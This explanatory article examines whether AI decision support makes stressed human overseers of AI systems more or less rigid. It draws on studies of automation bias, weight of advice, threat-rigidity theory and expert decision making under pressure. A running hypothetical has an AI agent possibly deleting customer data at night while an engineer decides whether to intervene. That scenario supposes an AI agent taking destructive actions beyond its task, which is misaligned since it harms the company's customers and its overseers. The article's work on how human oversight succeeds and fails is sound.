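# Does AI decision support make stressed human overseers more or less rigid?

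## What does it mean for an overseer to become rigid, and how is it measured?

Human overseers watch an AI system in operation and step in when it goes wrong. They increasingly rely on other software to score, rank or summarise what that system is doing. According to threat-rigidity theory, threat narrows the information people take in and concentrates control, so that they fall back on familiar responses. Decision support could counteract this narrowing by showing overseers alternatives they would not have thought of, or worsen it by supplying the interpretation they settle on.

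Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, to maintain its customer database. At 2:10 a.m., the engineer on duty gets an alert that the agent may be deleting customer data. The engineer can pause the agent, cut off its access, restore a backup or take the whole service offline, and has perhaps five minutes before the choice no longer makes a difference.

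The engineer is an overseer, a person who watches a system in operation and can question, stop or reverse what it does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this real-time oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their account, the capacity to intervene depends on having enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. The alert is AI decision support, which is machine output (a score, an alert, a summary, a recommendation) that informs a decision but leaves it to a person. Decision support in a fixed format is a structured assessment. The engineer's might show a threat level of "high", with the evidence for it (4,000 records gone in six minutes, at an hour when the agent is normally idle) and the evidence against it (the commands match a clean-up job that a manager approved last week). This is a status display, which describes what is happening. Adding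 the line "revoke the agent's access now" would make it a command display, which gives an action to take.

The engineer is under both acute stress and time pressure, which are easy to confuse. Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, distinguishes it from the chronic strain that builds up over a career, and adds that whether acute stress helps or harms performance depends on the clinician's own appraisal. Time pressure is a shortage of time. A person can be short of time but calm, as in a familiar drill, or frightened with the whole night to decide. An experimenter who puts a countdown clock on the screen therefore creates time pressure but may not create stress.

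### Acting too soon and holding on too long

People often use "panic" to describe two different ways the engineer can fail. One is to take the whole service offline in the first minute, without opening the log that shows the approved job. The other is to settle on an explanation, quickly or slowly, and keep it after the evidence no longer supports it.

Escalation means moving to a more drastic or less reversible action. (Gaube and colleagues also use the word for passing a decision to someone else, which is different and often sensible.) Fast escalation can be correct. Pausing an agent for five minutes does little harm and losing records may do a great deal, so an engineer may be right to pause at once on thin evidence. Escalation is panic-driven only when it results from stress rather than evidence, as when an engineer chooses a full shutdown on grounds that would not have convinced the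 same person under less stress.

Rigidity is failing to seek alternatives, or to change a judgment or plan, when the evidence calls for it. It doesn't have to involve drastic action. If the same alert had fired falsely three times last week, the engineer might dismiss this one as a fourth false alarm and leave the agent running even as the count of missing records climbs. This looks like composure, and a study that counted only shutdowns would miss it. Both failures can also occur in one person, who shuts the service down at once and then refuses to restore it even after reading the manager's approval.

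### What researchers can count

The most direct measure of rigidity is how many sources of information a person opens, and how many explanations they consider, before committing to an action. In the engineer's case, the explanations might be a malfunction, an intruder and a scheduled job. A low count indicates rigidity only if a cue the person skipped would have changed their answer, because someone who knows the system well may need only one cue. Naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with little time, high stakes and unclear information, is largely concerned with such people.

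Measuring whether people revise a judgment after contrary evidence comes closer to the definition of rigidity. An experimenter lets people form an initial judgment, introduces a contradictory fact at a fixed moment, and records whether they change course, how far, and after how long. Some trials must instead introduce weak or misleading information, because otherwise a person who changed course at every message would get a perfect score.

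Studies of machine advice more often count correct judgments that wrong advice overturns. This is one form of automation bias, in which people rely on machine output instead of checking for themselves, and so act on wrong advice or miss what the machine did not flag. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Wrong AI estimates overturned correct first assessments at a rate of about 7%, and the researchers cite rates of 6 to 11% from earlier work in other medical fields. This rate does not measure rigidity, because a pathologist who gives up a correct estimate has changed her mind. To test for rigidity, the experiment would have needed a further step that showed whether she clung to the AI's number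 when another slide contradicted it.

Missing a real emergency and stopping a harmless process are different errors, and people can trade one for the other. Signal detection theory handles this by separating two quantities. Sensitivity is the ability to tell real emergencies from harmless events. The response threshold is the amount of evidence a person wants before acting. Let H be the share of real emergencies in which the overseer intervenes (the hit rate) and F the share of harmless events in which the overseer intervenes (the false-alarm rate). Then

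sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a negative c means a readiness to intervene.

An invented example shows why d′ and c should be measured separately. Of 100 alerts, 20 are real. A calm overseer intervenes in 16 of the 20 real cases and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, so H is 0.80, F is 0.10, d′ is about 2.1 and c is about 0.2. Under stress, the same overseer intervenes in 19 of the real cases and 24 of the harmless ones, so H is 0.95, F is 0.30, d′ is about 2.2 and c is about −0.6. The overseer still tells real cases from harmless ones as well as before, but is much readier to act. A scorer who counted only the emergencies caught would record this as an improvement and miss the extra needless interventions. Whether the change is a fault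 depends on how much harm a needless shutdown does compared with a missed deletion.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this way of thinking to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to design tests for employees who must check an AI's work.

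The same arithmetic works for advice if adopting correct advice counts as a hit and adopting wrong advice as a false alarm. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, ranging from dermatologists to online crowd workers. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept the correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. A hit rate of 34% and a false-alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that these people could barely tell good advice from bad and leaned towards ignoring both. The analysis compares people with and without AI advice, not stressed people with calm ones, but it is a reason not to assume that overseers start out trusting the machine too much and that stress can only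 increase that trust.

### Weight of advice

Where a judgment takes the form of a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves it. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the engineer first estimates the chance of a real deletion at 20%, the structured assessment gives 80%, and the engineer settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice didn't change the person's estimate, and a value of 1 means the person adopted the advice fully.

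A high value can be a sensible response to good advice. Rosbach and colleagues, however, treat a substantial pull from the AI's figure as a sign of anchoring, which means being pulled towards the first figure or assessment one sees. Suppose the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about eight in ten of the events it rates at 80% turn out to be real. If it also draws on logs that the engineer has not read, the engineer would be wrong to stay at 20%.

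Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) note in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that the average of independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than a single one, so a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway towards the advice, is a rational use of it. Across 129 datasets and 17,296 participants, they found that people mostly moved less than halfway. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards those with a neutral description, and 48% towards those whose description suggested good quality.

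Rigidity is measured by how a person responds when later evidence contradicts their current judgment. If the engineer had accepted the tool's 80% estimate outright (a weight of 1), then dropped to 10% two minutes later after finding the manager's approval, that would be flexible use of the tool. A colleague who ignored the tool (a weight of 0) and stayed at 20% while a second monitor confirmed that records were disappearing would be rigid, despite being fully independent of the tool.

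The ratio also has technical problems. An engineer who starts at 78%, receives advice of 80% and ends at 84% gets a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio can fall below 0 or above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. It is undefined when the two are equal. Researchers often clip values outside the range to 0 or 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this may hide the true extent of anchoring.

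A group mean of 0.5 may come from people who all moved halfway towards the advice, or from a group in which half ignored the advice and half accepted it completely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this caution from earlier work by Soll and Larrick. It matters for the study of stress because if stress split a group into people who cling to their own view and people who cling to the machine's, both halves would have become more rigid, but the mean might not change.

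### Why the question needs four groups

Whether decision support makes stressed overseers more or less rigid is a question about an interaction, meaning that the effect of decision support may depend on how stressed the overseer is. To answer it, a researcher needs four groups: calm people with and without the aid, and stressed people with and without it. The figures below are invented and show the share of each group who revise their judgment after contrary evidence.

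| Invented figures | Without the aid | With the aid | Difference the aid makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 70% | 65% | −5 points |
| Stressed | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

The aid lowers revision by 5 points in calm conditions and raises it by 5 under stress, so the interaction is 10 points. By the same figures, stress lowers revision by 20 points without the aid and by 10 with it. Stressed overseers with the aid are therefore less rigid than stressed overseers without it, but still more rigid than calm overseers with or without it.

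Smaller designs would be misleading. Researchers who tested only calm people would conclude that the aid makes people rigid and might advise against installing it. Researchers who gave everyone the aid and varied only the stress would see revision fall from 65% to 55% under stress, but could not tell whether the aid had reduced the drop or caused it.

All four groups also have to start with the same initial assessment. If the AI's assessment is more alarming than the one people would form from the raw logs, the later evidence will contradict different beliefs in different groups, and their rigidity can't be compared fairly. One remedy is to give the unaided groups the same facts without the AI's score.

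With one judgment per person, such an experiment would need roughly 730 people in each group, more than 2,900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction of this kind at the usual 5% level. Testing the same people in every condition reduces that number. Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts, who worked with and without the AI and with and without a time limit. Their design has the four conditions needed, but it varied time pressure rather than acute stress. It also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI's advice without giving them later evidence that could move them back.

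### What recent work proposes to measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and found no agreed way to measure this. Ten take the "traditional view", in which following correct advice is good, following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Ten others record the person's own answer before the advice arrives, which allows two finer measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that the person keeps when the AI is wrong. The remaining two measure whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

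The choice changes the results. Take someone who gives a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer, and stays put. On the traditional view this is over-reliance. Researchers who compare first and final answers leave the case out, because the person never had to choose between the AI's answer and another one. For the study of rigidity the second treatment is better, since it does not blame the machine for an error that the person brought along. (Readers who take the weight-of-advice formula from the review's appendix should turn it over, because it appears there upside down and would give 2 for the engineer's case.)

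Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Raees and Papangelis also criticize researchers for mostly measuring one-off interactions and seldom tracking how reliance changes over time. This gap matters more here than the disagreement over scoring, because an experiment that ends once the person accepts or rejects the advice can't show whether they would hold to the AI's interpretation after contrary evidence arrived.

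One recent framework does follow people over time. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a Resilience Stress Test, in which the experimenter stresses the software by making the AI's advice worse, and measures how much of the person's earlier performance remains and how much returns. Liu tried the measures on existing data from five studies with 1,074 participants. As Liu describes them, none of these studies set out to put people under acute stress.

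The clearest result comes from a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of thirty trials. Participants' final choice was a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five, and 32.8% in the last five. Averaged over the two later periods, people kept 38.5% of their earlier performance. The moves they chose before seeing any advice showed no comparable drop, so the decline came from the AI's advice. The partial recovery from 20.8% to 32.8% is close to a measure of rigidity, because it shows how quickly people stop relying on a source that has become unreliable. They were slow to do so. Of the 48 participants with a usable baseline, only 8.3% got back to 90% of their own earlier level in the final five trials.

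Two more of the datasets show why resistance to AI advice is a poor measure of flexibility. When the advice was misleading, accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 34% after it among 244 non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% among 223 dermatology professionals. In the art group, people whose accuracy held up best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was good (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them seem to have discounted the AI's advice regardless of its quality, which protected them from its errors but limited how much it could help them.

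In a study of logical reasoning with 249 online participants, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their own performance judge it more accurately, but their accuracy on trials with misleading advice stayed about the same. An overseer can evidently get better at judging her own performance without becoming harder to mislead. Liu examined these datasets while developing the measures, so the results show that the measures behave sensibly on data that helped shape them. No new experiment has tested them yet.

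## Does stress make people rigid?

The claim that threat makes people rigid comes mainly from a 1981 article by the organisational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton. They reviewed existing experiments on stress, studies of conformity in groups and accounts of organisations in crisis, and argued that the same pattern appeared in all three. Researchers have since tested parts of the pattern on sailors, managers and laboratory volunteers, with mixed results. None of the participants had help from a machine, so the results concern only the effect of stress or threat.

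### The theory, step by step

In threat-rigidity theory, a threat is an event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. Amabile and Conti (1999) used this definition to apply the theory to companies that were laying off staff. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 article, describes two effects of threat. People process less information, because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels. Control also tightens, as influence passes to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. Both effects push the person, group or organisation towards the response it has learned best, which psychologists call the dominant response.

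A response that worked against earlier threats will probably work again if the current threat resembles them, but it fails against a new kind of threat and can make that threat worse.

Suppose a faulty clean-up script caused every earlier alert about the engineer's database agent, and restarting the agent always fixed the problem. At 2:10 a.m. the engineer restarts the agent. This fixes the problem in seconds if the script caused it again. But if an intruder has stolen the agent's password, the restart doesn't help, and the engineer wastes two of the five available minutes looking for the script's usual traces.

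For individuals, threat-rigidity theory rests largely on experiments from the 1940s and 1950s. Abraham Luchins's water-jar problems, a well-known test of rigidity from that period, illustrate a dominant response. A person has jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and must measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then use it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems like this, the person gets jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is quicker. Many people miss the shortcut, which matters little until they get jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, where only the shortcut works. According to the theory, people under threat should be more likely to get stuck on that last problem.

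For groups, the theory's prediction depends on what the members blame and whether they expect to succeed. If they blame something outside the group and expect to win, they draw together, back their leader, press for agreement and ignore solutions that don't fit the consensus. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, they disagree more and the leader loses influence. According to Psych Safety, people who cite the theory usually forget this second outcome. The theory would therefore predict that several engineers on a call will unite if they suspect an intruder and think they can stop the attack, but quarrel if they suspect that one of them misconfigured the agent.

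Staw and colleagues also used the theory to reinterpret groupthink, Irving Janis's name for the way close-knit groups talk themselves into bad decisions. Every case Janis based the idea on involved an external threat, so the threat, rather than the group's closeness, may have started the process.

In organisations, the narrowing has a different cause. According to *threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), class notes on the article, a crisis overloads communication channels, so people simplify their messages and rely on what they already know. Senior managers take over decisions, make procedures more formal and cut costs.

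Staw and colleagues were more cautious than many who cite them. They thought rigidity could help an organisation survive or help destroy it. They also warned that the studies they reviewed defined threat and control in overlapping but not equivalent ways, which made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. The parallel between individuals and organisations needs care. A frightened engineer who overlooks a log entry and a company whose managers get more email than they can read have both lost information, but a remedy for one may not help the other. Overseers usually work alone or in small teams, so the evidence on individuals and small groups matters most for them.

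### Acute stress in the laboratory

The usual explanation for rigidity in individuals is that stress narrows attention. J. A. Easterbrook argued in 1959 that as people become more aroused, they use fewer cues and drop peripheral ones before central ones. This can help at first, if the dropped cues are distractions, but it does harm once people lose cues they need. The engineer's central cue is the rising count of missing records. The manager's approval of a clean-up job, in a ticket from last week, is peripheral, but it is the fact that would change the engineer's mind.

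In a 2016 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas found that acute stress impaired working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between tasks or rules). This is some evidence that stress reduces flexibility, but switching rules in a short computer task is much simpler than giving up an explanation of an emergency. People may also make up for a weakness in one ability with another.

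*Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Melbourne on how acute stress affects more complex decisions. Each of the 42 participants came in on two days. On one day, they had five minutes to prepare a speech about their dream job. The experimenters then took away their notes and had them give the speech on camera to two unsmiling "experts" in lab coats. Next, participants did five minutes of mental arithmetic aloud, going back to the start after every mistake. The other day's session had no observers, camera or penalty for mistakes. As intended, the stressful session raised participants' levels of the stress hormone cortisol, widened their pupils and led them to report more negative feelings.

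Participants then made 72 decisions about packing a bag. For each, they saw a set of items with weights and values and had to say whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Stress had little or no effect on the quality of either easy or hard decisions. The researchers had expected it to reduce quality, especially on the hard ones.

The researchers then noticed that people had run out of time on about a third of the decisions, and analyzed those separately. On these decisions, stress lowered accuracy by five percentage points on average. Participants also said more often that no combination would work. When a working combination did exist, accuracy fell from 83% to 57% under stress and time pressure together. In signal detection terms, people's threshold for saying "yes" had risen. Average accuracy fell much less, which suggests that many of the extra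 "no" answers were correct.

In the eye-tracking data, people under stress and time pressure looked at more of the items but spent less time on each. This does not fit Easterbrook's account well, because their attention became shallower rather than narrower. An engineer in this state might open every log and read none properly. A researcher who measured rigidity by counting how many sources a person opens would then score the engineer as unusually flexible.

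This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers had not planned to study time pressure, and they did not assign it at random. They compared decisions where people ran out of time with decisions where they didn't, and people may run out of time on the problems they find hardest. Doroc says follow-up experiments are under way. The packing task also gave people no contrary evidence, so it did not test rigidity directly.

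### Groups under threat

In *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (1991), Driskell and Salas tested the prediction that stress concentrates authority in a team. If so, junior members should defer more to their seniors, and seniors should listen less to their juniors. Alternatively, stress might make everyone listen more.

The participants were 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each worked with a partner on a screen, who was actually a videotaped actor. The experimenters told some students that their partner was a higher-ranking lieutenant and others that their partner was a lower-ranking seaman. In the stress condition, the experimenters also told students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only their own final score would count for the team. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents, but no gas was released.

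On each of 25 slides, the student chose which of two checkerboard patterns had more white, saw the partner's choice and then gave a final answer. The researchers had picked slides on which neither answer was better supported, and arranged for the partner to disagree most of the time. The figures below, derived from the published results, show how often students switched to the partner's answer.

| Student's position | Without stress | With stress | Difference |
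|---|---|---|---|
| Junior to the partner | 43% | 59% | +16 points |
| Senior to the partner | 27% | 41% | +14 points |

Juniors deferred more under stress, as the theory predicts. Seniors also deferred more, by almost as much, although the theory predicts they would defer less. Driskell and Salas suggest that people who are unsure and under threat may be more eager to check their judgment against someone else's, or may want to share the responsibility if things go wrong.

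The experiment is good evidence against the idea that stress makes people tighten control in two-person teams. It is weaker evidence about rigidity, because the slides had no right answer. Students who changed their answers were easier to influence, but we can't tell whether they were right to change them. The partner was also the only source of information. Driskell and Salas accept that the leader of a large organisation, who has many sources, might respond to a crisis by relying on a few trusted people. They add that the tear gas was a background stress, which the students could not remove by answering well. An engineer whose agent is deleting records can end the threat by acting correctly, and people may respond differently to that kind of stress.

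The earlier studies that Driskell and Salas review also have conflicting results. Hamblin (1958) found that groups accepted their leader's suggestions more readily under stress. Lanzetta (1955) found that four-person groups under stress asked for one another's opinions more and competed less for leadership. Torrance (1967) found that in military teams under stress, members deferred more to their leaders and leaders also asked for more advice.

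Other researchers measured the quality of group decisions instead of who made them. In 1992 laboratory experiments by Turner, Pratkanis, Probasco and Leve, groups made poor decisions when the researchers made them feel cohesive and threatened their members' self-esteem. Groups that had an excuse ready for doing badly made better decisions, which suggests that members of the other groups had been protecting their image of the group. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* tracked groups through a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply solved problems less well, whether or not they had become more cohesive. This result is a correlation, and a group may well feel more threatened because it is solving its problems badly.

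The evidence closest to rigidity comes from *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental*. Its three studies concern people who disagree about a decision. Group members who felt unable to meet the demands of the situation (a state of threat) held more firmly to their initial views than those who felt able to meet them (a state of challenge), and processed information with more bias.

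Both states involve arousal, so an engineer with a pounding heart is not necessarily becoming rigid. Rigidity may depend largely on whether the engineer feels able to handle the problem, and *From 911 to Hospital* suggests the same about emergency clinicians. However, a disagreement in a meeting is a mild threat compared with an emergency, and these studies do not show how rigid people become in a real emergency.

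### Losses, risks and control

Research on managers faces a different difficulty because a well-known theory seems to predict the opposite. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to take risks to avoid a loss. In one of their problems, students and university staff chose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has a larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% preferred the certain 3,000.

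In threat-rigidity theory, Staw and colleagues expected threatened people to stay with what they know. In prospect theory, Kahneman expected a possible loss to speed up the search for solutions, including unfamiliar ones. In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) argue that the two theories concern different kinds of threat. Prospect theory is about losing resources such as money, usually at known odds, while threat-rigidity theory is about losing control, when people can't tell what their actions will lead to. For example, a manager who expects to miss a revenue target may gamble on a new product, while a manager who no longer understands the market keeps to routine.

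Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, tested this distinction on organisations and found that threats had the effects earlier work predicted. Threats that reduced control led to more internally directed actions, meaning changes inside the organisation rather than moves in its market. Opportunities did not have the predicted effects. The study compared organisations' actions and did not put anyone under acute stress.

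The distinction is useful but often hard to apply. George and colleagues report that managers' ratings of the two kinds of threat correlate at 0.50 to 0.56, so managers who expect to lose resources often expect to lose control too. The engineer faces both threats, since records are disappearing and nobody can explain the agent's behavior. George and colleagues also note that prospect theory's predictions move closer to threat-rigidity theory's when uncertainty and potential losses become extreme.

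"Risky" and "drastic" also mean different things, since a drastic action can be safer than doing nothing. Suppose that shutting the service down will certainly cost the company $20,000 in lost orders, while leaving it running carries a 60% chance of losing records worth $40,000. The expected loss from leaving it running is $24,000, so shutting it down is better on average. But leaving it running also offers a 40% chance of losing nothing, and prospect theory predicts that many people would take that gamble.

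Srivastava tested the two kinds of threat separately in *Threat, Opportunity, and Network Interaction in Organizations* (2015). In the first of two experiments, 158 senior leaders at a health care company listened to a voicemail in which an actor playing their chief executive announced a reorganisation. They then read an imaginary conversation with a trusted colleague. Depending on the group, they stood to gain or lose from the change and had more or less control over it. The second experiment used the same story with 129 employees of other organisations.

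People named more colleagues they would talk to when they stood to lose than when they stood to gain, and the difference was larger among lower-ranking employees. Having little control increased the number of colleagues named by people who generally believe that they shape their own lives, and reduced it among people who attribute what happens to them to outside forces.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every threat makes people take in less information. But the participants were imagining a reorganisation that would unfold over months, and they did not have to talk to anyone. A person can also consult ten colleagues and listen only to those who agree. Still, the finding on control suggests that the same loss of control could make one overseer call for help and another withdraw.

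A more recent experiment shows how easily researchers can mistake caution for rigidity. *Opportunities, Threats, and Strategic Choice* (2025) gave 95 managers from Norwegian firms scenarios of gain and loss and asked how many changes they would make to their business, such as altering prices or reorganising. They averaged 4.76 changes when facing a gain and 3.45 when facing a loss. The paper counts this difference as support for threat-rigidity theory.

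But the managers may have read the scenarios correctly. In the least risky one, doing nothing brought a guaranteed gain of 50 units, while making changes brought an expected gain of 80. In the riskiest, doing nothing brought a guaranteed loss of 50, while making changes brought an expected loss of 125. An unstressed person comparing expected values would also have made changes in the least risky scenario and avoided them in the riskiest.

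The count of changes is also a doubtful measure of rigidity because it includes familiar responses. The paper explains that a rigid response means falling back on familiar methods, not a lack of action, but soon afterwards describes rigidity as "an inability to act". If a firm has always met a downturn by cutting prices and reorganising, a manager who does both again has made two changes and may be as rigid as one who does nothing.

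Such slips seem to be common. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of work on the theory for the *Journal of Management*. They concluded that the theory is popular but researchers have strayed from its assumptions and core arguments, and they asked for clearer accounts of which threats produce rigid responses. A long list of papers citing the theory is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Some researchers also dispute the pattern itself. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that established firms threatened by a new technology often respond actively and inventively, rather than merely clinging to the old one.

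### Shutting down or waiting

If threat pushes people towards the response they know best, what they do in an emergency depends on what they have practised. Rigidity leads to escalation only if escalation is the practised response. An engineer who has rehearsed the full shutdown every month will tend to shut the system down. Dismissing false alarms is also practice, so an engineer who has dismissed forty this year will tend to dismiss the next alert.

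Organisations seem to work this way too. *Strategic Response Hierarchies as Reaction to Environmental Threat* (1994) describes how they meet familiar threats with ready-made sets of actions in a predictable order. A company might instruct the engineer to restart the agent, then cut off its access, then take the service offline. An engineer who works through that list while the records keep vanishing would look panicked, because they take a more drastic step every minute. But they would be following a routine, without ever asking whether the deletions are legitimate.

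Aviation gives an example of rigid inaction. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, which Driskell and Salas describe, captains pretended to become partly incapacitated during the final approach to landing. About a quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take over. First officers routinely leave such decisions to the captain, so deference may well have been their best-learned response. However, the study did not compare stressed crews with calm ones, so some first officers might have hesitated even without stress.

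Practice probably doesn't fully explain the effects of stress. The Melbourne participants had no obvious reason to have practised saying "no", yet they said it more often when stressed and short of time. Stress may make people more pessimistic as well as more reliant on habit. Pessimism could make an overseer more likely to shut an agent down if they fear what it is doing, or less likely if they doubt that a shutdown would help.

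One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train half the overseers to shut a system down at the first alert and the other half to wait for confirmation. They would then put some of each half under acute stress and give everyone the same mixture of real and false emergencies. If the response to stress depends on practice, stress should lower the threshold for intervening (c) in the overseers trained to shut down and raise it in those trained to wait. If stress mainly makes people pessimistic about what the system is doing, the threshold should fall in both groups. Researchers would then give everyone evidence that their first decision was wrong, to see whether stress had also made people rigid.

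## Do experienced people escape rigidity under pressure?

If people under threat fall back on what they have practised, those with long and varied practice should have better responses available. Field research on fire commanders and naval officers partly supports this. Experienced people often choose a workable action in under a minute without comparing it with any other, and some abandon their first explanation as soon as events contradict it. But experienced people also stick to plans and judgments for too long, sometimes with fatal results.

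The evidence comes from interviews, simulations and accident investigations, none of which compared stressed people with calm ones, so it shows how experts behave under pressure but not how much of that behavior the pressure causes. Naval researchers did compare teams with and without a new decision aid, but the evidence that naval officers get stuck comes from earlier tests without the aid.

### Deciding without comparing options

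A fire spreads too quickly for a commander to follow the textbook method of listing the options, scoring each on several criteria and picking the one with the highest total. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco expected commanders to save time by comparing only two options. But in the 1985 interviews reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), they found that commanders had considered only one option most of the time.

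The researchers used the interviews to build the recognition-primed decision model, which became central to naturalistic decision making. Klein (1993) explains in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that the field studies people at work because laboratory experiments usually remove the high stakes, changing conditions, time pressure and experience that shape real decisions.

In the model, a person first recognizes the situation as a familiar type. This brings to mind what they can realistically achieve, which cues to watch, what should happen next and which action usually works. They then imagine carrying out that action. If they foresee no problem, they go ahead. If they see a flaw, they adjust the action, or reject it and consider the next most typical one. In the simplest cases, they act without imagining the action first.

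In one rescue, a commander went through the whole sequence. He arrived to find a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. He thought of the standard harness, but it straps on from the front, and when he imagined turning her over, he saw that this would endanger her and his crew. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawback. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder. It has one buckle and can be put on from behind. He had considered four options, one at a time, in less than a minute.

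The belt was too big for her, and she slipped through it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked better. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer treated ropes as a main rescue tool. An expert who relies on recognition quickly finds a workable option, but only among those that the situation brings to mind.

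The engineer with the database agent might recognize the familiar pattern of a faulty clean-up script and respond with the usual restart. That pattern would also lead the engineer to expect the deletions to stop within seconds. If they continue, the engineer has reason to think this was the wrong pattern.

A fire officer may have saved his crew by noticing a failed expectation of this kind. He led them into a burning house and they sprayed water at the back, where the fire seemed to be. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot but also very quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water didn't fit the pattern of fires he knew.

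### What the interviews can show

The 26 officers had between 12 and 37 years of experience. Each described a challenging or unusual incident from beginning to end without interruption. The interviewers then went back over the incident, built a timeline and asked about each decision point, a moment when the officer could have done something else. Interviews usually took about two hours.

The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points. Officers recognised a familiar type of situation at 127 of them (81%) and took the action that went with it. They compared options at 18 (12%) and had to invent one at 11 (7%). They estimated that 132 of the decisions took less than a minute, not counting the time they spent working out what was happening.

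The 81% figure depends heavily on what counts as a decision. The officers rarely thought they had made one. When they couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have considered, and sometimes suggested an alternative. Including more of these moments raised the share of decisions that seemed to need no comparison. But the researchers had chosen unusually hard incidents, which should have produced more deliberation than an ordinary shift would.

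Officers may also have forgotten options they considered for only a second or two. The officers probably weren't just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear, since the interviewers had expected comparisons and asked about those first. But the researchers didn't formally check whether different people would code the same interview in the same way, and they didn't study whether the decisions were correct. They offered the model as a hypothesis that the interviews suggested but did not confirm.

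The main weakness of the interviews for studying rigidity is that the researchers found only three decision points where a mismatch changed someone's mind, including the one in the house with the basement fire. The interviews are therefore much better evidence that experts decide quickly than that they revise their decisions quickly.

They also show what happens when people face an emergency outside their experience. One winter, a tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and the oil caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Fire chiefs from six small towns had never seen anything like it. They struggled for two days to find a plan, then took a third day off to think. The fire was contained after a week, largely thanks to consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. The local chiefs had to compare or invent options at 12 of 22 decision points, against 17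 of 134 in the other incidents. They had no response that fitted and for long periods did very little, rather than clinging to a familiar response as threat-rigidity theory might suggest.

### Naval officers

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, studied air-defence officers on a type of US Navy cruiser. The officers work in a room where the crew combines radar and other reports and decides how to respond to approaching aircraft. In 14 real incidents, the researchers identified 183 decisions, 103 about what was happening and 80 about what to do.

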